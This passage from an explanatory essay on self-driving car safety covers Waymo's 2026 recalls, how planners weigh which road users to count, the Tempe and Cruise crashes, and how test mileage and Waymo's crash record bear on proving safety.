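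The June recall followed 13 events, which Waymo described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Six cars in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a ramp and entered planned construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said that in the May events the system had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. According to the amended filing that NHTSA received on 2 July, the remedy is new software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one.

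Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. Between 1 October and 6 November, its cars entered closed lanes eight more times. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that the company updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into coned-off freeway lanes.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that another car tried to overtake a police patrol that was slowing all the traffic behind it, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway driving across the country and said that nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane events. Rivers gives 4,488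 vehicles for both November recalls, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis, citing closed freeway* mentions a report of 3,871, the figure from June.

The hand-signal recall did follow a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car had obeyed an officer directing traffic, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall. The company described both November recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach".

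### What a recall reveals about a safety cost

A recall does not show that a term was missing from the planner's objective, because the unwanted behaviour can also result from a fault elsewhere in the system. In April, the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the ramp closure signs. A planner could assign a very high cost to entering a closed road and still enter it if it had no information that the road was closed. In the school-bus recall, the change that set off the failure was in prediction. Waymo's explanation does not make clear how much of the May failure came from poor recognition of the construction zone and how much from the way the system weighed it against other hazards.

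In the flood case, the fault seems more likely to lie in the decision itself, because the car detected the water and kept going. The planner may have assigned too low a cost to driving into water. But the system had detected only *potentially* impassable water, so it may have underestimated the depth, or given more weight to the risk of stopping on a fast road. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without seeing the planner's objective, which Waymo does not publish.

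Waymo came closer to identifying a faulty cost in an earlier recall, in June 2024, after a robotaxi had hit a telephone pole in a Phoenix alley. The company said that its software had assigned the pole a low "damage score". It also corrected its map, which lacked the hard edge of the road. Poles were evidently on the list of things to avoid, or at least had a score, but the score was wrong.

### New dangers or old rules

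In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan sees the recalls as items on a practically endless list. Hogan argues that driving is social behaviour and that drivers constantly improvise with waves, nods and glances. Hogan's examples are a car that loses sight of the person directing traffic, a person directing traffic who is not a police officer, and a detour that leads to a freeway the car is not allowed to use. Hogan sees "a million more what-ifs" and expects companies to solve them as they arise, through further recalls.

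The opposing view is that the cars broke a few general rules that everyone already knew. Long before robotaxis arrived, Texas law required drivers to stop for school buses and stay stopped. PATH's researchers had listed roadworks and police directions years before Waymo's cars drove between the cones. Drivers also know not to enter deep water. A designer could have written each of these rules beforehand without special foresight.

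The rolling police roadblock is a harder test, because many drivers have never heard of one. A patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on, to open a gap in the traffic ahead. Hogan was confused on first meeting one in California, but slowed down and stayed behind the police car. That supports the case for general rules, since a driver can follow a police car that is controlling traffic without knowing why it is there. A rule to slow down when in doubt would also have helped, but it would not always be enough, since the car that entered the floodwater had slowed down.

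The repeated failures also suggest that the main problem is handling known dangers reliably, rather than a supply of new ones. Koopman argues that many rare dangers are a problem because fixing one does nothing about the next, but Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to handle the same danger. They entered closed freeway lanes in April, May, October and November, with new software or operating measures in between. By June at the latest, Waymo's engineers knew that construction zones belonged on the list, and the difficulty was getting the cars to recognise them and respond correctly every time.

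Whether these events count as repeats depends on how finely someone describes them. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance that the next event will be of a new kind at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events. The two freeway recalls describe 24 events. If they all count as "entered a closed lane", no kind has appeared only once and the estimate is 0/24, or zero. If the description includes the position of every cone, the signs, the light and the surrounding traffic, each event is the only one of its kind and the estimate is 24/24, or one. (The method assumes independent events, which these were not, as seven took place on one day.)

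A safety cost can cover all 24 events with a single term that equals 1 in a closed lane and 0 elsewhere, without listing the arrangements of cones. But the car must still recognise a closed lane from the cones in front of it, and there is no obvious limit to how they can be arranged. This favours combining written rules with learned recognition, as DriveJudge does. It is weaker support for learning the whole cost from labels, because recognising the closed lane is harder than writing the rule.

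However, recalls are a biased sample of unsafe driving, because police officers, school districts and regulators mostly notice breaches of existing rules. If a robotaxi changes lanes so sharply that the driver behind has to brake, there may be no citation, collision or recall. Apart from the attempt to pass the police patrol, the recalls include almost none of the aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes that concern Chirra and colleagues. The recalls are therefore good evidence that a few known rules cover many serious failures, but not that known rules cover everything a careful driver would avoid.

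Developers can also shorten the list by restricting where a car drives. Waymo restricted driving on flood-prone roads and then on freeways, in both cases before it had a final remedy. A car that never uses a freeway needs no rule for a rolling roadblock there. Hogan notes that the fleet is again running mainly on local roads and minor state highways, but those roads also have lane closures, school buses and officers directing traffic.

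## Which road users a safety cost must count

Local streets also bring a self-driving car close to many more people than a freeway does. Chirra and colleagues say a safety cost must account for all of them. Many engineers disagree, because human drivers attend to only a few road users at a time, and a planner that does the same can analyse each one more carefully.

### How an actor enters the cost

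A planner usually receives several predicted trajectories for each actor, each with a probability. The Uber planner of Sadat and colleagues has an overlap term that equals 1 if the ego vehicle would hit the actor on a predicted trajectory and 0 if it would miss. The planner averages these values, weighted by probability. If a cyclist has a 10% chance of swinging out into the ego vehicle's path and otherwise stays clear, the average is 0.1.

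Another term covers passing too close. It squares the distance by which the car intrudes on a safety margin and scales the result by the car's speed. If the scaling is proportional, a 0.5-metre intrusion at 10 m/s adds 0.5² × 10 = 2.5 to the cost at each moment, and the same intrusion at 5 m/s adds half as much. The term is zero when the car is stopped, even if someone walks up to it.

Scaling by speed removes the advantage that the Driver simulator's hand-written cost gave to fast passes. When a car passes a standing pedestrian at twice the speed, the cost per second doubles but accrues for half as long, so the total is the same. The term therefore favours neither speeding up nor slowing down.

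For vehicles ahead, the planner computes a following distance that is safe even if the vehicle in front brakes hard. It gives each vehicle less weight the further it is to the side of the car's path, rather than sorting vehicles into lanes to decide which one the car is following. A van half out of the lane therefore counts for less than one straight ahead. For a pedestrian who may enter the lane, the planner sets a stopping point and penalises any trajectory that goes past it, because a simple penalty for being close to the pedestrian would let the car swerve round them to keep moving.

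*LookOut* (Cui, Casas and colleagues, 2021) describes a later Uber planner that computes the collision cost separately for each class of road user, so designers can penalise hitting a pedestrian more heavily than hitting a van. The cost is right only if the software has recognised the pedestrian.

### Counting the checks

Suppose a planner has 100 candidate trajectories and 20 actors in view, with six predicted trajectories for each actor and 40 time steps. Each plan then needs 100 × 20 × 6 × 40 = 480,000 overlap checks. At ten plans a second, that is 4.8 million checks a second, which an ordinary processor can handle.

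A safety cost becomes much harder to compute when the planner considers combinations of the actors' possible actions. Twenty actors with six options each have 6²⁰ joint futures, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. A computer that assessed a billion of them per second would need about 42 days to score one candidate trajectory.

| Actors counted | Separate checks | Joint futures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72,000 | 216 |
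| 8 | 192,000 | 1.7 million |
| 10 | 240,000 | 60 million |
| 20 | 480,000 | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |

Random sampling does not avoid the problem. In *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, Trautman (2017) found that, for a robot moving through a crowd, the number of samples needed to cover the joint possibilities grows as 2^(2nT), where n is the number of people and T is the number of steps the robot looks ahead. Five people and ten steps require 2¹⁰⁰ samples, or about 10³⁰.

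### What separate treatment loses

Suppose a van and a cyclist wait at opposite ends of a narrow street with room for only one of them, and the self-driving car's path crosses that street. Each has a 50% chance of setting off in the next few seconds. They watch each other, so if one goes, the other waits. The chance that one of them will be in the way is therefore 50% + 50%, or 100%, but a planner that treats their decisions as independent calculates it as 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%.

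| How the two actors behave | True chance that someone is in the way | Chance if treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Van and cyclist: exactly one goes | 100% | 75% |
| Two strangers who ignore each other | 75% | 75% |
| Parent and child holding hands: both go or neither | 50% | 75% |

The planner takes too much risk around the van and cyclist and is too cautious around the parent and child. Trautman warns of both errors in planners that model a robot and the people around it independently. A planner that adds the two actors' overlap costs gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in every row, so its total does not distinguish the three situations.

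Joint futures are also useful because a car can wait to see which one unfolds before choosing how to respond. Cui and colleagues point out that at a four-way stop, either the north–south traffic or the east–west traffic can move, but not both. A planner that must commit to one long trajectory may brake early for a future that is unlikely or even impossible.

The system predicts 15 futures for the whole scene and learns to choose futures that call for different responses from the car. The planner considers about 240 actions for the next second and about 260 ways of continuing each one. It scores each action by its worst outcome across the 15 futures, then adds the cost of the best continuation for each future, weighted by that future's probability. The car can therefore hold its speed for now if it could still stop comfortably should an unlikely future begin to happen.

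In simulations based on difficult recorded drives, this planner collided in 7.9% of cases, while a standard planner given the same predictions collided in 12.8%. All the published percentages fit 164 simulations for each planner, which would mean 13 collisions against 21.

The best rival system, which predicted each actor separately, had 14 collisions by the same measure. Two rivals that predicted actors jointly but used the standard planner had 18 and 19. Joint prediction reduced collisions only when the planner prepared a response to each predicted future. LookOut also travelled 12% farther than the best rival, so it did not avoid collisions by driving timidly.

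Another approach treats traffic as a game in which each driver minimises a personal cost, given what the others do. Liu, Tseng and colleagues (2023), in *Game Projection and Robustness for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, explain that designers often solve such games for two drivers at a time, because the computation can grow exponentially with the number of players. This can make a car overcautious or even cause a deadlock in which nobody moves. They instead replace the game with the closest one in which a single function tracks every player's gains and losses. That game is much easier to solve, but the car must still estimate what other drivers want.

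### The case for counting fewer actors

Three actors have only 216 joint futures, so a planner can examine them all. Supporters of selecting which actors to count argue that three are often enough.

The main evidence comes from *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), in which people watched 20-second recordings from Waymo's cars and marked every actor whose presence influenced the driving. Five people labelled each scene, with instructions to include an actor when in doubt, and one vote was enough to count an actor as relevant. Even so, they marked only 13% of actors on average. The relevant actors were on average 28 metres from the car, compared with 49 metres for all actors.

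Distance and common sense do not always show which road users are relevant. Of the relevant actors, 24% were each chosen by only one of the five labellers, so a single labeller would have missed many of them. The instructions also excluded chains of influence. If the ego vehicle follows a queue of five cars, labellers were to mark only the last car, the one directly ahead of it. But when the first car brakes, four drivers have to react in turn before the last car slows down. If each takes one second to react, a planner that tracks the first car gains about four seconds of warning.

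Roelofs and colleagues then deleted the irrelevant actors and tested whether neural networks still predicted the ego vehicle's path correctly. Each network proposed six trajectories, and its error was the average distance between the recorded path and the closest proposal. The deleted actors had not influenced the driver, so the error should have stayed the same, but it rose or fell by 25% to 38% on average. For one network, the error fell in 43% of cases, so the increases and decreases largely cancelled out and its average error rose by only about 5%. In a few scenes, the prediction shifted by several metres.

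One likely reason is that the networks had learned to infer the shape of the road from parked cars, so a selector that removes those cars also removes useful information about the road. Training with some stationary actors missing made one network slightly less sensitive to their removal.

Driving policies have the same weakness. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, removed all the other vehicles from recorded scenes, which should make driving easier. Both the imitation-learning policies and the reinforcement-learning policies left the road more often and made less progress.

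### Choosing ten actors

Engineers can rank road users by importance without ignoring any of them. *Agent Prioritization for Autonomous Navigation* (2019) proposes ranking them by their effect on the planner's decisions, so that the car can give more computing time to the important ones. In *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, Ivanovic and Pavone apply a similar idea to testing. They give a prediction error more weight when the planner's cost is sensitive to it, so a mistake about a car behind a wall counts for little.

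Bosio, Woelki and colleagues (2025) tested a stricter version in *RDAR* with the robotaxi company Zoox. A selector scored every actor, and a trained driving policy received only the ten highest-scoring ones. The selector was trained by reinforcement learning. If hiding an actor led to a collision, the selector received less reward and became less likely to hide similar actors. The test used 12,000 ten-second scenarios from American streets.

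| Actors shown to the driving policy | Scenarios with a collision | Scenarios with a traffic-light violation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.68% | 1.02% |
| Ten chosen by the selector | 0.77% | 0.92% |
| Ten nearest | 1.34% | 0.90% |
| Ten at random | 12.5% | 0.38% |

The selector did well. The gap between 0.77% and 0.68% is about 11 collisions in 12,000 scenarios, which could be due to chance. Many researchers select road users by distance, but choosing the nearest ten roughly doubled the collision rate. In the last row, the policy that ignored most road users committed the fewest traffic violations, so designers should not judge a selector by violations alone.

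The selector must still process every actor to score it, so it saves work only in the later stages. Any gap in the reward will also appear in the selector's scores. If the reward doesn't count a pedestrian being soaked by a passing car, the selector will learn to treat pedestrians beside puddles as irrelevant.

A smaller experiment also supports counting only a few road users. *MAPLE* (2026) describes training in which some nearby actors react to the ego vehicle. Driving improved as the number of reacting actors rose from one to eight, and the researchers stopped there because they expected little benefit from more. But vehicles made up over 99% of the actors in the benchmark's validation scenes, so the result provides almost no evidence about how many pedestrians a planner should consider.

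### How to test whether an actor matters

A planner's decision can stay the same when a relevant road user is removed, so removing road users one at a time can fail as a test of relevance. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) gives the example of a car waiting to turn left while two others approach. If either approaching car is removed, the turning car still has to wait for the other, so the test classifies both as irrelevant. The paper's method instead starts with an empty road and adds one road user at a time. Each approaching car then makes the turning car stop, so the method correctly classifies both as relevant.

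Adding actors one at a time has the opposite weakness, because it can miss an actor that matters only when another is present. Suppose a lorry has stopped ahead and another car is driving alongside. If only the car is added, it has no effect, because the ego vehicle has no reason to leave its lane. With the lorry there, the car determines whether changing lanes is safe.

| Scene | Remove one actor | Add one actor to an empty road |
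|---|---|---|
| Two approaching cars, either of which blocks a turn | Misses both | Finds both |
| Stopped lorry ahead, car alongside | Finds both | Misses the car alongside |

Testing every combination would catch both cases, but 20 actors have 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million planner runs.

Lusvarghi and colleagues measure an actor's relevance by how far it shifts the planned trajectory, averaged over five seconds. They trained a small model to predict this number at one junction, using 10,000 simulated scenes that contained only vehicles. The model takes 0.9 milliseconds per actor, so it could score 30 actors in 27 milliseconds.

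Lusvarghi and colleagues conclude that their measure is more accurate than human labels when a car stops at the junction and gives way. People had marked such a car as relevant, but the planner ignored it. However, the simulator had given the planner the car's true future, including the stop. A real planner would not have this information, so the labellers' caution seems reasonable. The measure identifies the actors that changed this planner's decision and may miss others that deserved attention.

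### What a network notices

Instead of a separate selector, some researchers use attention, the weights a neural network gives to different parts of its input. *Importance is in your attention* (2022) reports that these weights can rank actors by their effect on the ego vehicle's plan.

How much attention a driving policy gives other road users depends partly on its reward. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) compared policies with the same architecture and training data but different rewards. One reward penalised violations such as collisions and rewarded progress. Another added penalties for speeding and for a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, as well as a bonus for comfort. In the scenes where attention responded most to danger, the policy with the fuller reward gave other road users 3.9% of its attention when risk was low and 6.8% when it was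 high, compared with 2.5% and 4.6% for the policy with the simpler reward. The two policies had nearly the same accuracy, so an ordinary benchmark score would not have revealed the difference.

This is modest evidence that penalising near misses teaches a policy to attend to other actors before anything goes wrong. But the comparison used only one trained policy for each reward, and attention weights do not always show what drives a decision. The policies also received data on only the eight nearest actors, so no reward could have taught them to attend to actors farther away.

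A policy that receives data on every actor may still fail to identify the one that matters. Jeon and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a policy's internal signals to recover its predictions of where nearby vehicles would go. Before a collision, the signal for the danger area close to the car became strong only in the last ten time steps, or one second, but a car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 8 m/s² needs 1.7 seconds to stop. Altering the internal prediction for another vehicle changed the planned path in about six out of ten cases, so better predictions could help these policies plan.

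### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph. A car at that speed can stop in about 34 metres, given a response time of half a second and braking at 8 m/s².

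The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Each time the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a bicycle would continue along its lane. It detected the imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. A feature intended to prevent false alarms then delayed braking by a second, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

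The investigators found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. They also criticised Uber's safety management.

The self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg had her on its list of actors for more than five seconds before the crash, so including every actor would not have saved her. In the car's predictions, she seemed to be either standing still in another lane or moving along it. An overlap term is zero if every predicted trajectory misses the car, however heavily the designers weight collisions, and a stopping rule for pedestrians does not apply to an "unknown object". The crash is still a serious warning about selecting which actors to count, because a selector using the same predictions would probably have ranked her as irrelevant.

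### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's 2024 report includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to Exponent, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

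California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles to keep them still after this kind of crash.

The first impact shows what a planner misses when it predicts road users separately. Separate forecasts of the woman's walking and the other car's driving would not put her in the Cruise car's lane, because the danger came from what would happen if the two collided. A joint forecast might have included that collision, but few systems learn from enough crashes to predict where a person will land.

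The dragging had a different cause. A cost that adds up the danger to every tracked actor leaves out anyone the software has stopped tracking, so pulling over can look safe. Designers could make the software keep an actor on its list after losing sight of them, especially when they were last seen close to the car. They could also forbid the car to move after a collision until it has accounted for everyone nearby. Neither remedy requires joint prediction, and the second is a simple written rule.

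Supporters of selection can therefore accept both crashes as evidence against dropping people from the cost and still defend ranking. The separate checks take little enough computation to run on everyone, including unknown objects, while the joint predictions, which take much more, are reserved for the few highest-ranked actors. Bosio and colleagues suggest using their scores in this way. A collision with any actor then still has a cost, and the ranking determines only how closely the planner analyses that actor.

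### People the car cannot see

A child hidden behind a parked van is not on any list of detected actors. The labelling by Roelofs and colleagues might not help, because the van can hide someone without visibly affecting the driver.

Designers can account for hidden road users by adding an imagined one at the edge of the hidden area, as RSS does for vehicles. If the imagined road user is a child 1 metre from the car's path who runs at 2 m/s, the child reaches the path in half a second, before a car with that response time has begun to brake. To be certain of avoiding a collision, the car would have to crawl past every van that could hide a child or leave much more room.

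The alternative is to multiply the harm by the chance that someone is there. The table assumes that a child steps out 8 metres ahead of the car, and that the car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s².

| Speed before braking | Speed on impact | Time lost over 50 metres, compared with 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 48 km/h | – |
| 40 km/h | 33 km/h | 0.9 s |
| 30 km/h | 10 km/h | 2.4 s |
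| 20 km/h | Stops in time | 5.4 s |

Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h removes most of the impact speed and delays the car by 2.4 seconds. Suppose that an impact at 48 km/h kills the child half the time, that one at 10 km/h almost never does, and that a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour. The delay then costs about 1.3 cents. With the US Department of Transportation's value of $11.6 million for preventing a death, slowing down is worthwhile if the chance of a child stepping out at that distance is greater than about one in 435 million.

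By this calculation, a car should slow down beside parked vans on most streets where children live, but might reasonably keep its speed on an industrial estate at night. The decision depends on a probability too small for a developer to measure van by van, so someone has to estimate it from the type of street, the time of day and accident records.

The planner must also identify which hidden areas matter. Lusvarghi and colleagues use their relevance model to map where the presence of another vehicle would change the ego vehicle's plan. They suggest that a car could direct its sensors and planning towards those areas in advance. Multiplying each value on such a map by the chance that someone is there would give a rough priority for each hidden area. Mapping where a child's presence would change the plan would require a new model, because they trained theirs only on vehicles.

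## What checking costs and whether a driving record can replace it

Anyone who adds a term to a safety cost, such as one for hidden children or closed lanes, must then check that the car drives better with it. Chirra and colleagues mention the computing time and human judgement that checking requires, but it can also require an enormous amount of driving, because the worst outcomes are so rare that a test fleet may never encounter them. If a fleet crashes far less often than human drivers do, gaps in its safety cost may not matter, and much of this checking might be unnecessary.

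### Simulating the driving

Calculating a cost such as the ellipse in the Driver simulator takes almost no time, but generating the driving to score takes much longer. Jaeger and colleagues report that resetting the CARLA simulator for a new trip can take up to 60 seconds in the current version of its test suite. An untrained policy crashes often, so it needs many resets. If each trip lasts 10 seconds, or 100 steps, collecting 10 million steps takes 100,000 trips. At 60 seconds per reset, a single simulator would spend 69 days resetting.

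Jaeger and colleagues avoided most of this delay by keeping each simulator in one town and preparing the routes in advance. They could then collect 10 million steps and train the Roach planner on them in 32 hours on one graphics processor. The 300 million steps behind CaRL's best result took a week on eight graphics processors. Those steps amount to about 8,300 hours of driving, or 137,000 kilometres at CaRL's average test speed. American drivers cover about 1,000 times that distance for each road death. GigaFlow can simulate far more driving in a similar time, but it does not draw a three-dimensional world as CARLA does.

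The effort of testing also depends on how other road users behave. In open-loop tests, which take the least effort, the planner only proposes a trajectory for a recorded scene. In a closed-loop test, the car drives on and has to deal with the results of its own decisions. Song and colleagues note that many researchers regard closed-loop simulation as the gold standard, although it takes a lot of computation and is hard to extend to varied scenes.

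Closed-loop tests can use log replay, in which the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. Suppose the recorded driver sped up to clear a junction, and the planner brakes instead. The car behind follows its recording and hits the ego vehicle, though a real driver would probably have braked. Reactive traffic avoids this false collision, but a planner can then push into gaps and rely on the simulated drivers to give way. The choice of traffic also affects comparisons between planners. On nuPlan, CaRL beat the previous best learned planner by 1.7 points in replayed traffic and by 7.9 points in reactive traffic.

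### Asking people once

Labelling each new policy's driving takes a lot of work, as the label counts for the Driver simulator showed. Waymo's Rater Feedback Score reduces this work by reusing the ratings in the company's dataset of rare scenes to score new trajectories.

Finding suitable scenes also takes effort. Xu and colleagues describe a trial in which a program searched 6.4 million miles of recorded driving and selected 6,888 miles. People then rejected about 70% of that selection as too ordinary. The program looked mainly for situations on a written list, such as aggressive cut-ins or flooded roads, so it could miss dangers that weren't listed.

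For each chosen scene, a trained rater finds the earliest moment when the critical event is visible. A model generates up to 64 possible trajectories, and a program narrows them down, usually to fewer than 12. Raters choose three to score, and at least one must be good driving.

The program compares a new trajectory with the rated ones at 3 and 5 seconds. At 40 km/h or more, it allows a difference of 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways at 3 seconds, and of 1.8 and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. At walking pace the tolerances are half as large. Let d be the sideways or lengthways difference divided by its tolerance, whichever is larger, and let s be the rater's score. The new trajectory earns

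s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0).

The program takes the best result across the three rated trajectories, averages the two times and applies the minimum score of 4.

Suppose the best-rated trajectory, with a score of 10, steers round a stopped bus. At 3 seconds, a planner's trajectory is 0.8 metres to the side of the rated one, which is within the tolerance, so it scores 10. At 5 seconds it is 2.7 metres to the side, so d is 1.5 and it scores 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2. If the other two rated trajectories are far away, the final score is 6.6.

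The tolerances are too wide for judging clearance. If the rated car passes a cyclist at 3 seconds with 1.5 metres to spare, a planner that leaves 0.6 metres can still get the full score. The method is better for checking whether a planner chose the right manoeuvre than whether it carried it out safely.

Xu and colleagues checked the score by changing a model in ways that ought to improve it, such as giving it more cameras. Its score rose in steps from 7.14 to 7.39. This is reassuring, but it does not show that people would prefer the higher-scoring trajectories. The score's main advantage is that the same 1,437 ratings of the 479 validation scenes can be reused to score any number of planners. For the separate test scenes, Waymo limits entrants to six submissions every 30 days, which makes it harder to tune a planner to the raters' choices.

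### How many miles without a death

Neither simulators nor raters can establish how often a car will kill someone on real roads. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much test driving it would take to establish this rate, using the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark.

Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile, here 0.0000000109. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers could still go a long way without a death by luck. For 95% confidence that the fleet is safer than that, the distance must be so long that such luck has only a 5% chance:

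(1 − F)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock calculate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to complete the test. By the same reasoning, a single death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate precisely, or showing a modest improvement, takes far longer.

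| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

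Large improvements are easier to detect. If a fleet halved the death rate, the distance needed to detect the improvement from deaths would fall from 11 billion miles to about 1.1 billion. But a new software release can change how the car drives, so strictly speaking the count should start again with each release.

The calculation assumes that nothing is known about the car's safety beforehand. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving record adds to the confidence engineers already have. Suppose they are 90% sure that the car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and otherwise expect it to equal the human rate. After 76 million miles without a death, they can be 95% sure that the lower rate is correct. This is far fewer miles than Kalra and Paddock's test needs, but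 the engineers must have good reasons for the initial 90%.

### Testing rare events on purpose

Kalra and Paddock list accelerated testing among the alternatives to ordinary driving. Engineers stage dangerous situations in a simulator or on a test track, then weight each result by how often the situation occurs on real roads. The overall crash rate is the sum, over all kinds of situation, of

(how often it occurs per mile) × (chance of a crash when it occurs).

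Suppose another car cuts in at close range once every 100,000 miles, and the self-driving car crashes in one of every 1,000 such cases. That is one crash per 100 million miles. A fleet in ordinary driving would need a billion miles to produce ten of these crashes, while engineers could produce ten by staging 10,000 cut-ins.

The estimate depends on knowing how common each situation is. If close cut-ins are three times as frequent as assumed, the car will crash in them three times as often as estimated. The estimate also omits any situation that nobody stages, so this method has the same problem with incomplete lists. Simulated drivers that learn which manoeuvres to try can reduce this problem. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained such drivers and reported that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than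 with ordinary driving.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system had only 6 of 14 required competencies and crashed about once every 332 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also uncovered previously unknown unsafe scenarios. These results support testing by outsiders before deployment, but ordinary driving would soon have exposed a system this weak, and accelerated tests save the most time on cars that rarely crash.

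Past crashes are another source of tests. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each driver with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These tests cover only crashes that people have already had, and a self-driving car may crash in ways that people do not.

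### Waymo's record

Waymo's published comparison with human drivers is the strongest case for relying on the driving record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The human benchmark comes from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo counts its cars' crashes regardless of fault.

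| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes (approximate) | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 13 | 95% | 92–98% |

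The intervals were calculated from approximate crash counts using the standard Poisson method. They treat the human benchmark as exact, so they leave out some uncertainty. For example, Waymo raised the injury benchmark because an estimated 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and the reduction would still be 74%, compared with 82%.

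Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. It has driven close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but their calculation assumes no deaths and uses a national death rate that includes freeways.

An independent study supports this result. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Self-driving companies had to report even trivial contacts, while human drivers often report nothing. The researchers therefore read the description of each crash and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower,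 with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

The judgements were subjective, and the mileage came from Waymo. But the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo, and the gap is too large for a few misjudged crashes to explain. Almost half of the 64 cars had nobody inside, which helps to explain why injuries fell by 81%, more than crashes did. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

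Few other companies publish enough mileage for this kind of comparison. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) therefore compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage and covers every company that reports crashes to the regulator. Its results agree with Waymo's finding that junction crashes and single-vehicle crashes fell the most. The mix of crash types cannot show whether a company's cars crash less often overall.

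### What an average can hide

A fleet can have a low crash rate and still repeat a specific fault. Suppose its cars illegally pass stopped school buses 100 times a year, and each pass has a one-in-a-thousand chance of seriously injuring a child. The fault would cause one serious injury every ten years on average. Waymo's comparison implies about 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, so the fault would barely change the total, though most parents would still want it fixed.

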